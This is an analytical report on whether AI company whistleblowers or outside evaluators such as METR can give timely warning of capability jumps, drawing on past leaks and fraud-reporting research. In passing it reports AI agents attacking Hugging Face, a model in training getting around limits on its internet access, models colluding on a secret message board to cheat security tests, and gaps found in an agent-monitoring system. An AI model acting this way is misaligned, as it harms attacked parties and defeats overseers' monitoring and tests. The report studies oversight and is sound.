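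Others argue that a warning system built on whistleblowers fails whenever the employees who see a capability jump are too frightened to report it, or those who would report it are working on another project. Required reports and outside evaluators with standing access would provide information whether or not an employee was alarmed. Staff would then be a backstop, revealing what developers leave out of the reports.

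UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of TechCrunch's coverage, reports that Anthropic compared its agreement with METR to banking oversight, where regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. This is perhaps the best analogy for the arrangement, because the inspectors examine the books without waiting for an employee to resign in protest. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute cites the view that dangerous capabilities and unreliable corporate pledges now call for "external verification rather than self-attestation".

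Parts of such a system already exist. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI developers, lists incident reports, standards for testing models and risk-management practices among the requirements of California and EU law. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic writes Risk Reports, publishes them with some redactions and aims to have credible outsiders review them.

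Evaluators have also shown that they can learn about hidden models without an employee risking their job to leak information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. METR found that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

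Outsiders can also notice things that staff have missed. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal system for monitoring AI agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, discovered several new vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI's engineers, who had far more time and access, had either not found them or not fixed them.

The agreement that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 goes further than either of those exercises by giving METR staff "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this as roughly the same access that the company's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic can still require some redactions, but METR may publicly question them as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Outsiders could at least learn from such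 a dispute that Anthropic was withholding something the evaluators considered important.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access so far. Anthropic plans two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio's review of the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report is an example. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.

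Even METR cannot see everything, because its agreement excludes model architectures, customer data and legally privileged material. Anthropic thinks architectures have a high risk of leaking, according to Hindustan Times. Excluding them leaves a serious gap in early warning, because a new design can itself cause a capability jump. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had raised concerns inside the company about designs that could speed up progress while making models harder to understand or control. An evaluator who saw only test results might notice a jump without learning what caused it, or whether the next model would still write out its reasoning in a form that people could check. The public would still depend on staff for that information.

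METR's six staff also have limited time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes the agreement but says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their capacity just keeping up with internal documents. Employees could help by telling them where to look.

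Reports have a different weakness, which is that the company under examination writes them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, it had five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This is much more than a journalist would get, but reviewers can only ask about what they have reason to suspect, while an employee can bring up something nobody thought to ask about.

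Scheduled reports can also be slow. Anthropic produced risk reports in February and August 2026, and METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research on 5 November, at least two months after the report. If reports came six months apart and each review took two more, a jump just after one report could go without an outside assessment for eight months. On the four-month doubling trend, the length of tasks models can complete would quadruple in that time. Evaluators with standing access inside the company would not need to wait for the next report, which is a good reason to prefer that arrangement over reports alone.

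But standing access works well only if staff speak candidly. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with employees, along with timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. Interviews need to be private mainly because people may say less when their managers are listening. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, said colleagues were telling him they were "afraid to talk to third parties now". He is a party to that dispute, and OpenAI says it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information. But if he is right, the fear that deters whistleblowers would also keep some of the evaluators' best sources from talking to them.

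The companies' power to choose their evaluators adds to the problem. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open during negotiations. A reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid conflict with the company, and an employee might reasonably wonder how hard that reviewer would push on a difficult disclosure.

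Evaluators can therefore reduce the need for courage, though they don't remove it. An engineer needs less nerve to answer a question from someone the employer has invited in than to call a reporter. The engineer also doesn't have to decide alone whether the evidence amounts to a capability jump, because METR's staff can compare it with what they have learned elsewhere in the company.

### Where the views part

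Most people in this debate want more than one kind of warning. OpenAI's policy permits reports to government, the 2024 signers asked for internal channels, and evaluators need employees to talk to them. People disagree about how far staff disclosure can be relied on, and that depends on four factual questions.

- **Whether insiders speak in time.** The case for relying on staff needs them to speak while someone can still respond. If they usually wait until after they have left, or until harm has occurred, scheduled reports would be better despite their delays.
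- **How many would speak.** A large company can afford to have most of its employees stay silent, as long as the few who speak include someone who saw the evidence. A restricted project with a dozen staff has much less margin.
- **What stops them.** Fear of dismissal or of losing equity calls for a different remedy from doubt about the evidence, loyalty to colleagues or a belief that nobody will act. The companies' channels could help with some of these but would do little for an employee who distrusts the leadership.
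- **Whether law alters it.** Legal protection can make an employer pay for retaliation, but an employee must know about the law, trust it and have a concern that it covers. In the test case no one has broken a rule, so a law that protects only reports of violations would not help the engineer.

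## What AI company staff have disclosed, and how late

Few disclosures by AI company staff have known dates for both the event and the first public report of it. There are enough for a first look at whether insiders speak in time, but too few for confident statistics. The disclosure most like the test case concerns an OpenAI project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star").

### The Q* letter

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and took him back within days. Reuters, in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), reported that several researchers had written to the board before the firing about a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Its two sources described the letter as one item in a longer list of the board's grievances. One of them said that a new model, given vast computing resources, could solve certain mathematical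 problems. The model performed only at the level of grade-school pupils, but its results had made researchers very optimistic about what would follow.

The evidence that this letter existed is weak. Reuters never saw a copy, could not verify what Q* could do, and got no reply from the researchers said to have written it. One source said OpenAI had acknowledged the project and the letter in an internal message. A company spokesperson said the message only alerted staff to certain news stories, without commenting on their accuracy.

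The Verge then reported that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had nothing to do with the firing. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* points out that The Verge had one source for this and Reuters had two. A week later, two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger that no letter had arrived and that perhaps nobody had written one, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023). The number of sources doesn't settle whether the board received a letter, because they are all anonymous and The Verge's source may be one of The Messenger's two.

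If the letter was real, the warning came quickly. The day before he was dismissed, Altman told a summit audience that he had been in the room for a major advance "in the last couple weeks". If he meant Q*, the researchers warned the board within about two weeks. The story was public by 23 November, when *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) relayed it.

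But the board would have had little evidence to act on. A model that can do school mathematics is not frightening in itself, so the directors would have had to trust the researchers' judgement about where it might lead. Very early warnings probably have this problem in general, because staff who write sooner have less evidence to show.

### Two secrets that lasted more than a year

Another case involving an unreleased model took much longer to become public. In 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release to the public until March 2023. The two companies' joint safety board was supposed to review new models before release.

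Daniel Kokotajlo described the test in a New York Times article in June 2024. He said he had heard that Microsoft went ahead without the safety board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. Microsoft denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. Platformer observed that the test was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, and it was second-hand.

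Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation in which an OpenAI employee took Tasha McCauley, then a company director, aside as she left a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4 after the New Yorker article appeared. If the Indian outlet has the order of events right, the public waited more than three years to learn that the basic claim was true.

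OpenAI also kept quiet about a theft in early 2023, when a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which carries the New York Times report. They also informed the board, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), which is from the same report.

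The public learned of the breach on 4 July 2024, from two people who spoke anonymously. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI had not alerted the FBI or other law enforcement, and that nobody thought the hacker was linked to a foreign government. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, had sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024, but the order of events does not show that the memo was the reason.

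Several hundred people probably worked at OpenAI when executives described the breach in April 2023, given that more than 700 employees threatened to resign during the crisis that November. Even so, no account reached the public for 15 months. In the earlier illustration, by contrast, only three independent witnesses gave a better than even chance of a useful warning. Many employees may have thought that the breach was no danger to the public. If so, they were silent because they agreed with the company, and better legal protection would not have changed that.

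### Faster leaks about testing

Complaints about rushed safety tests have come out sooner. In spring 2024, some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol so that GPT-4o could launch in May. OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the model before the testing began. Three people described the pressure anonymously to the Washington Post that July.

The following April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* puts the time at six months for GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

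Shorter tests can weaken early warning because some abilities take time to find. AIWI says insiders described dangerous capabilities that had emerged only after two months of the old six-month testing period. The insiders also said that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of models than the ones it released. Both disclosures show how a company might overlook a capability jump. But the 2024 leak does not seem to have led OpenAI to allow more time for testing, given what its testers were saying nine months later.

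### Coxon and Robinson

The best-known departures of 2026 revealed much less new information. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined earlier that year. Few employees could have been better placed to notice a model performing better than forecast.

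Coxon did not describe any such model. In posts that Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* reproduces in Croatian, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and gambling with people's lives. He wrote that people building the technology sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he also told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues spoke of "crunchtime" and "endgame", and that events could be out of control by the end of 2027.

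Coxon's most informative claim was that executives and leading researchers chose reasonable-sounding words in public while expressing fear in private, which outsiders could not have observed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports some support from a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* adds that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. These statements could give an official reason to worry, but they don't identify which model to ask about.

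Coxon's resignation came between two other events, and the timing suggests a causal link but doesn't prove one. On 26 August, METR published its investigation of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal, in text carried by Hindustan Times, that the report was "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". He resigned 13 days after it was published. Four days after he resigned, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed with its central call.

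Coxon's own account is good evidence for the link between METR's report and his decision to leave. In his case, an outside evaluator's public report on one AI developer's models alarmed a researcher inside another, whereas early warning is usually expected to come from insiders.

The link between Coxon's resignation and the chief executives' statements is much weaker. Amodei had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and Altman had said in a podcast interview that the industry might have to pace development. Other events that week could also have influenced them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that on 6 September OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" while raising serious unresolved questions about AI that helps to build its successors. Coxon may have affected the timing or tone of their statements, but the sequence of events cannot show that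 he changed their minds, and an endorsement does not show that either company slowed down because of him.

Coxon seems to have repeated the warning in testimony. CBS News' October article *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* came with a video about testimony in which an "Anthropic whistleblower", presumably Coxon, stood by what he had said.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, left the company in October 2026 after more than three years. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" (quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*).

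His main complaint was that OpenAI fixed safety problems after they appeared instead of designing systems to tolerate mistakes, as nuclear engineers and aviation experts do. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thought he should have stayed and fought for change from inside, but found this nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast.

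OpenAI had already reported the two incidents Robinson used as examples. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* identifies them as the Hugging Face attack and a later case in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access. In the later case, the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. Robinson added an expert's judgement about what these failures had in common. That could help a regulator decide what to require, but it came too late to give early warning of either incident.

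OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. It also said it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down.

### How long the public waited

The table adds two leaks to these cases, one about Meta's rules for its chatbots and the other a press report on the design of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI disputes that report, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). The delay is the time from the event to its public disclosure.

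| Case | Event | Public | Delay | Recipient | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India | 2022 | June 2024 | 17–29 months | An OpenAI director, later the press | Safety practice, with an unreleased model | No known official action |
| Intrusion at OpenAI | Early 2023 | July 2024 | 15–18 months | Press; the board already knew | Security practice | No known official action |
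| Q* letter (disputed) | Autumn 2023 | November 2023 | Two or three weeks | Board, then the press | Capability | Disputed role in Altman's firing |
| GPT-4o tests | Spring 2024 | July 2024 | 2–3 months | Press | Safety practice | No known official action |
| Shorter tests at OpenAI | Not known | April 2025 | Not known | Press | Safety practice | No known official action |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Not known | August 2025 | Not known | Press | Safety practice | Letters from 44 state attorneys general; Senate investigation |
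| Astra's design (disputed) | Not known | September 2026 | Not known | Press | Capability and safety practice | Leak investigation by OpenAI |
| Coxon's resignation | No single event | September 2026 | None to measure | Public | General alarm | Chief executives endorsed pacing; link unproven |
| Robinson's resignation | Incidents already public | October 2026 | None to measure | Public | Safety practice | Reply from OpenAI |

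Only four cases have dates firm enough to estimate a delay. The median delay is nine or ten months, but two were three months or less and the other two were at least 15. Without the disputed Q* letter, which no reporter has seen, the median rises to between 15 and 18 months.

Models could change a great deal during either delay. On the four-month doubling trend, the best model could handle tasks about five times as long after nine or ten months, and 13 times as long after 15. METR estimates that the doubling time was around seven months when the India test and the intrusion took place. Even at that rate, task length would more than quadruple in 15 months. If a leak came after two or three months, task length would have grown by only 40% to 70% on the faster trend.

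The slow disclosures also appeared within five weeks of each other, although the events they described were probably months apart. Staff seem to have been responding to developments in 2024. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in April, the company had promised in May to stop enforcing its non-disparagement terms, and the departures of the senior researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had encouraged other former employees to speak. The disclosures came when speaking had become easier, whereas an early-warning system would need people to speak when the danger arises.

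Both of the faster disclosures came when reporters were already asking questions about OpenAI, in one case because of Altman's firing and in the other because of a major product launch. A capability jump during internal use might have no public event attached to it, so reporters would have no particular reason to call. So few cases can only suggest that press attention sped up disclosure, but if it did, these two are a poor guide to how quickly staff would disclose such a jump.

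### What the disclosures were about, and who acted

Staff have mostly disclosed how companies behave, perhaps because outsiders can easily understand what is wrong with skipping a safety review. Only the Q* letter and the Astra report concerned what an unreleased model could do or how its design improved it, and both remain disputed. The India test also involved an unreleased model, but the complaint was about the missing safety review.

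Lack of detail was less of a problem. Seven of the nine cases included a specific claim that someone with access could check, such as how long a test lasted or whether a review took place. Coxon expressed general alarm and made a claim about private conversations, and Robinson relied mainly on facts that were already public. Their named statements attracted a lot of attention, but the anonymous leaks usually gave an investigator more to check.

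The leak about Meta has the clearest official consequences. AIWI describes a 200-page internal document, approved by the company's legal team and chief ethicist, that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. After its publication, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation. Officials could understand the harm without a theory of AI progress, and they had a document to ask about. The engineer in the test case might have neither a document nor a harm that officials could understand so easily.

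In nearly every case the public learned through the press or a public statement, and no regulator is known to have received the information first. Former staff complained to the SEC in 2024, but about OpenAI's contracts, not a model. Disclosure through the press reduces lead time because a regulator that reads a leak in a newspaper still has to decide whether the matter falls within its powers, and then ask the company for evidence.

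Warning someone with power at the company did not guarantee action. A director heard about the India test, apparently well before the public did, and the board received Aschenbrenner's memo on security. Responsible people therefore heard of problems sooner than the dates of public disclosure suggest. But there is no sign that OpenAI's board investigated the India test, and Aschenbrenner's memo did not lead the company to tell the public about the breach.

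Advocates of staff pressure can point to better results elsewhere. Wiblin describes the criticism of a leaked federal AI bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would have limited states' power to regulate. It is not clear who leaked the draft. Anthropic said within weeks that it would rewrite the provision on states, though Wiblin thinks the promised changes leave the main problem in place. The company responded that quickly because critics had a text to object to and Congress had not yet passed the bill.

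The most encouraging precedent for disclosure before release comes from Google. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking questions inside the company about Dragonfly, a censored search engine it was secretly building for China. He then resigned and went public, and AIWI says his advocacy contributed to the project's termination. But cancelling a model that already does much of a company's research would be harder than cancelling a product like Dragonfly, and news of the model's abilities might encourage rivals to build their own.

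### Warnings that never became public

The table includes only warnings that became public, so it may be wrong about staff in both directions.

Warnings that succeed inside a company may never become public. If an engineer persuades a manager to delay a dangerous project, there may be no resignation, leak or newspaper story. One example surfaced only because the New Yorker wrote about it years later. OpenAI executives had discussed a "countries plan", under which governments would compete to fund the company. One person in the discussions was aghast at the idea of selling the technology to Vladimir Putin. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman says he was not serious about the plan. Staff may have stopped other plans in the same way without anyone outside finding out.

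Confidential reports to government are also missing from the press accounts. An official who receives a good tip has reasons to keep it secret, especially if it contains information that would help a rival developer or a foreign state. The press accounts could therefore understate how often and how soon staff warn regulators.

Other missing cases would make the record look worse. Some employees saw something alarming and said nothing, and others told a manager who took no action. Nobody knows how many such cases exist, so no one can calculate what share of serious concerns reaches someone who can act.

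The record of recent events can also include only quick disclosures. A disclosure that takes 18 months, for example, cannot yet have appeared if the event happened after about May 2025. If the next few cases all have short delays, staff may have become quicker to speak, or the slower disclosures may just not have appeared yet.

AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, six from named people and 16 from anonymous ones. Some company-level change followed in all six named cases. These cases give insiders examples of what can happen, but they don't establish a success rate, because cases that changed something are more likely to attract attention and leave a record.

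### Who spoke first

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by starting with known events inside AI developers, rather than known disclosures, and checking who first told the public about each one.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face itself disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face took at most five days to disclose the attack, while the slow staff disclosures took more than a year. But a victim can only report an attack that has already happened, so its disclosure gave no lead time to prevent that harm.

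The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in the spring a group of OpenAI's models began to collude on how to cheat in cybersecurity tests, exchanging ideas on a secret message board. Staff did not notice for weeks. The models wrote the evidence down inside the company's own systems, but nobody had read it, so no employee was ready to blow the whistle. Staff might have given an earlier warning if they had noticed sooner, but neither courage nor legal protection shortens the time it takes to notice.

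Evaluators and companies have revealed hidden capabilities without a whistleblower. In its November assessment, METR disclosed three unreleased Anthropic models, roughly one to four months after their training ended. At least one had finished training while Coxon still worked there. His resignation did not bring it to light, perhaps because he didn't know about it, considered its details confidential, or found it no more worrying than the general trend.

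OpenAI itself announced another hidden advance on the day Coxon resigned. Axios reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, more powerful than Astra, had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. The proof was excellent advertising for OpenAI, but the company would have less reason to announce that a model had taken over most of its research, particularly if the news might bring in regulators.

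Outsiders know of four hidden models through METR and OpenAI, and staff do not appear to have publicly revealed any of them first. Staff may have been the first to reveal Q* and Astra's design, if the disputed reports are right. This comparison is incomplete because it cannot include capability jumps that nobody has revealed.

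## How often and how fast employees report in other industries

There are too few AI cases to show how often staff see a problem and stay silent, but research on corporate misconduct gives a rough idea of how many problems employees reveal and how long they take. That research covers thousands of cases, and some studies start from the misconduct rather than the disclosure, so they can include problems that no employee reported.

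### Who reveals corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed against companies in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept only US companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. Further filtering left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the alleged fraud.

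Management or the board revealed 64 of the frauds, mostly around a change of leadership or a financial crisis. Employees revealed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, revealed 14.5%, industry regulators and the media 13% each, and the SEC 7%. Outsiders who relied on employees alone would have missed about five in six of these 152 frauds.

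The three economists credited each disclosure only to the person or organization that started it. Sherron Watkins, the famous Enron whistleblower, does not count by this standard because the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal started that disclosure before her. The economists also accept that employees may have secretly tipped off some of those they credited, so the 17% figure could be too low.

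All of these frauds eventually came to light. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated how many frauds never do. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. From late 2001, its former clients had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors searched for other frauds like Enron's. The economists compared how often older frauds surfaced at these companies and at companies with other auditors.

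Suppose a share F of companies commit fraud, whoever audits them. In normal times a fraud comes to light with probability d, and under the extra scrutiny with probability s. Frauds then surface at a rate of F × d among ordinary companies and F × s among Andersen's former clients. Dividing the first rate by the second removes the unknown F:

(F × d) / (F × s) = d / s

Since s cannot be more than 1, the ratio is an upper limit on d. The best estimate of the ratio was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45, so roughly two-thirds of frauds, and perhaps more, went undetected. Individual measures of fraud gave ratios from 0.29 to 0.52. The method would underestimate detection if Andersen's clients were already more dishonest than other companies, but earlier research had found no difference in the quality of Andersen's audits.

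Employees revealed about 12% of the 216 frauds in the first study. If only a third of frauds ever surface, employees are the first to reveal about 4% of all frauds. This figure is crude because the two studies define fraud differently and neither can count secret tips. It is still useful as an estimate of how often employees reveal a problem when one exists.

### Money and legal protection

Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees have a much better chance of a reward than most other employees. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of healthcare frauds and 14% of frauds in other industries.

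They tested other explanations for this gap, but it remained after they allowed for regulation and the number of management layers typical of each industry. Frivolous suits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere, so the prospect of money had not flooded the courts with bad claims. The sample contained only about 27 employee whistleblowers, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But successful claimants collected $46.7 million on average, which is certainly enough to influence people. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee of Baruch College, who found that state versions of the law can also help deter fraud.

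The evidence for protection without rewards is less encouraging. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies more protection against dismissal for reporting fraud, and required boards to set up anonymous channels for accounting concerns. The employees' share of disclosures then fell from 18% to 13%. But the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, so the employees' share could have fallen even if they reported as often as before. The data also end in 2004, soon after the law took effect.

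Job protection does not stop colleagues from shunning a whistleblower or other employers from refusing to hire one. More than a third of the employees who revealed frauds in the study hid their identity. Of the about 17 who gave their names, 14 (82%) said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Many of them told reporters, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't". The percentage is imprecise because the group is so small.

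When a case leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records awards of more than $60 million to 48 people and denied claims from 275 people. Award totals vary a lot from year to year. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) records more than $255 million for 47 people, including about $98 million shared by two of them.

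The SEC also encourages people to report sooner by reducing awards for unreasonable delay, as it did with eight awards in fiscal 2025. It may pay more to people who used their company's internal channel, but does not require this. The 2025 report does not say how many recipients went to their employer first. In the late 2010s, the agency said that about four in five recipients who were company insiders had raised their concerns internally first or understood that their managers already knew. The chance of a large award evidently did not lead most successful whistleblowers to bypass their employers.

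The federal AI bills offer no rewards, and the SEC's formula, which pays whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty, would be difficult to apply to a capability jump. The engineer in the test case would receive nothing because there would be no penalty.

### How long frauds run

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys its members every two years about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audits. Employees provided 55% of the tips, so they brought roughly a quarter of all cases to light. That share is higher than in the study of large US companies, partly because ACFE also counts tips that never left the organisation. ACFE's cases are also much smaller than those in that study, with a median loss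 of $104,000.

The typical fraud had run for 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, while 5% lasted more than five years. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of eight months, those by managers 14, and those by owners or executives 23. Staff may hesitate longer to report their bosses, or the bosses may be better at hiding what they do. Either explanation would make early warning less likely for a project that a company's leaders run themselves.

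These figures include the time before anyone suspected anything, so employees may have reported quickly once they knew. The full interval still matters for early warning because the danger grows even when no one has noticed it.

Tips were common but not especially fast. Frauds uncovered by a tip had lasted 12 months, compared with seven for those caught by automated monitoring and six for those found by surveillance. Automated monitoring and surveillance may catch frauds that are easier to detect. Still, the comparison gives some support to the view that AI companies should have standing monitoring and on-site evaluators rather than wait for an employee to speak up.

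A formal reporting channel may help too. Frauds lasted 11 months at organisations that had one and 17 months at those without. Some of this difference probably reflects better management overall, and ACFE's data leave out undetected frauds, which may have lasted much longer. The median duration was 18 months in the 2016 edition, fell to 12 by 2022 and has not improved since.

### What employees say they do

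Surveys find much higher reporting rates, because most of them count telling a manager as a report. Gallup found that 23% of employees had witnessed or known of unethical behaviour. Of those, 43% had reported it, half of them to their manager. Wetherell and Pendell, also at Gallup, write in *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior* that employees overwhelmingly plan to report what they see, but only 40% do, seven percentage points lower than before the COVID-19 pandemic.

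Other surveys found higher reporting rates. According to the Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024), one in three employees who knew of misconduct did not report it, so about two-thirds did. The survey covered more than 12,000 working adults in 16 countries, according to IESEG's *IBE 2024 Ethics at Work survey*. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit, found a reporting rate of 69% in the United States in its *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). But Ethisphere, a company that sells compliance services, found in its *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025) that half of all witnesses stayed silent.

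The true reporting rate could be from 40% to about 70%, depending on what a survey counts as misconduct and whom it asks. Even the low end is far above the 4% of large frauds that employees seem to reveal first. The surveys include bullying and other everyday offences, and they count complaints that go no further than a supervisor. Employees at an AI developer could therefore report many of their concerns internally while almost none reached a regulator.

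Employees who report misconduct often say they suffer retaliation. In the nonprofit's 2018 US results, 44% of those who had reported misconduct said so, up from 22% in 2013. The figure was 46% in both its 2020 and 2023 global reports, which Jaeger describes in the trade press. Some employees may blame their reporting for a poor review they would have received anyway.

Reducing retaliation does not necessarily bring more reports. Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2025) found that US employees were less likely to perceive retaliation than in 2020, but also less likely to report misconduct when they saw it. Doubt that anyone will act may deter employees as much as fear of retaliation does, and a law against retaliation does not address that doubt. In Gallup's survey, 22% of the employees who stayed silent thought nothing would happen, 20% feared retaliation and 9% had had a bad experience with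 an earlier report. The Institute of Business Ethics found that doubt and fear were the two main reasons, at 34% each.

EY's *Global Integrity Report* found that 43% of board members had chosen not to report a concern about misconduct in the previous two years, compared with 19% of employees. Directors probably have more concerns to begin with, so this does not prove that they are more likely to stay silent about any one of them. But it gives little reason to expect that, when only a few senior people know a secret, their standing will lead them to reveal it.

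### Where the comparison breaks down

Fraud breaks a known rule and usually leaves documents behind. The culprit had forged physical documents in 39% of ACFE's cases, and only 11% involved no attempt at concealment. An employee who finds a forged invoice can hand it to an official who knows which law it breaks. Identifying a capability jump requires a judgement about how much a model has improved and why that matters. The engineer in the test case could produce test scores and work logs, but a colleague might look at the same evidence and see ordinary progress.

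In about 35% of the fraud cases where Dyck and colleagues could identify the employee who blew the whistle, avoiding legal liability seemed to be a motive. An engineer who notices a capability jump at an AI developer lacks this motive, because keeping quiet about it carries no legal liability.

Late reports are also more useful in fraud than they might be in AI. Fraud losses build up over time, from a median of $40,000 for schemes caught within six months to more than $1.1 million for those that last over five years, so even a slow whistleblower can save money. An AI catastrophe might happen all at once, and a report made a week later would help investigators but come too late to prevent it.

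Some differences make a capability jump easier to report than fraud. Fraudsters hide their work from colleagues, while a company that uses a powerful model for its research has to let some staff work with the model. Those staff can report a jump without accusing a colleague of a crime. They may also find it easier to discuss what they have seen, and correct one another's mistakes, before anyone reports outside the company.

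### Challenger: a warning in time

Engineering disasters are a closer match in that the warnings often depend on expert judgement. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was for freezing weather, and the engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings in the booster joints too stiff to seal properly, letting hot gas escape.

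Thiokol first recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers disputed the evidence. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

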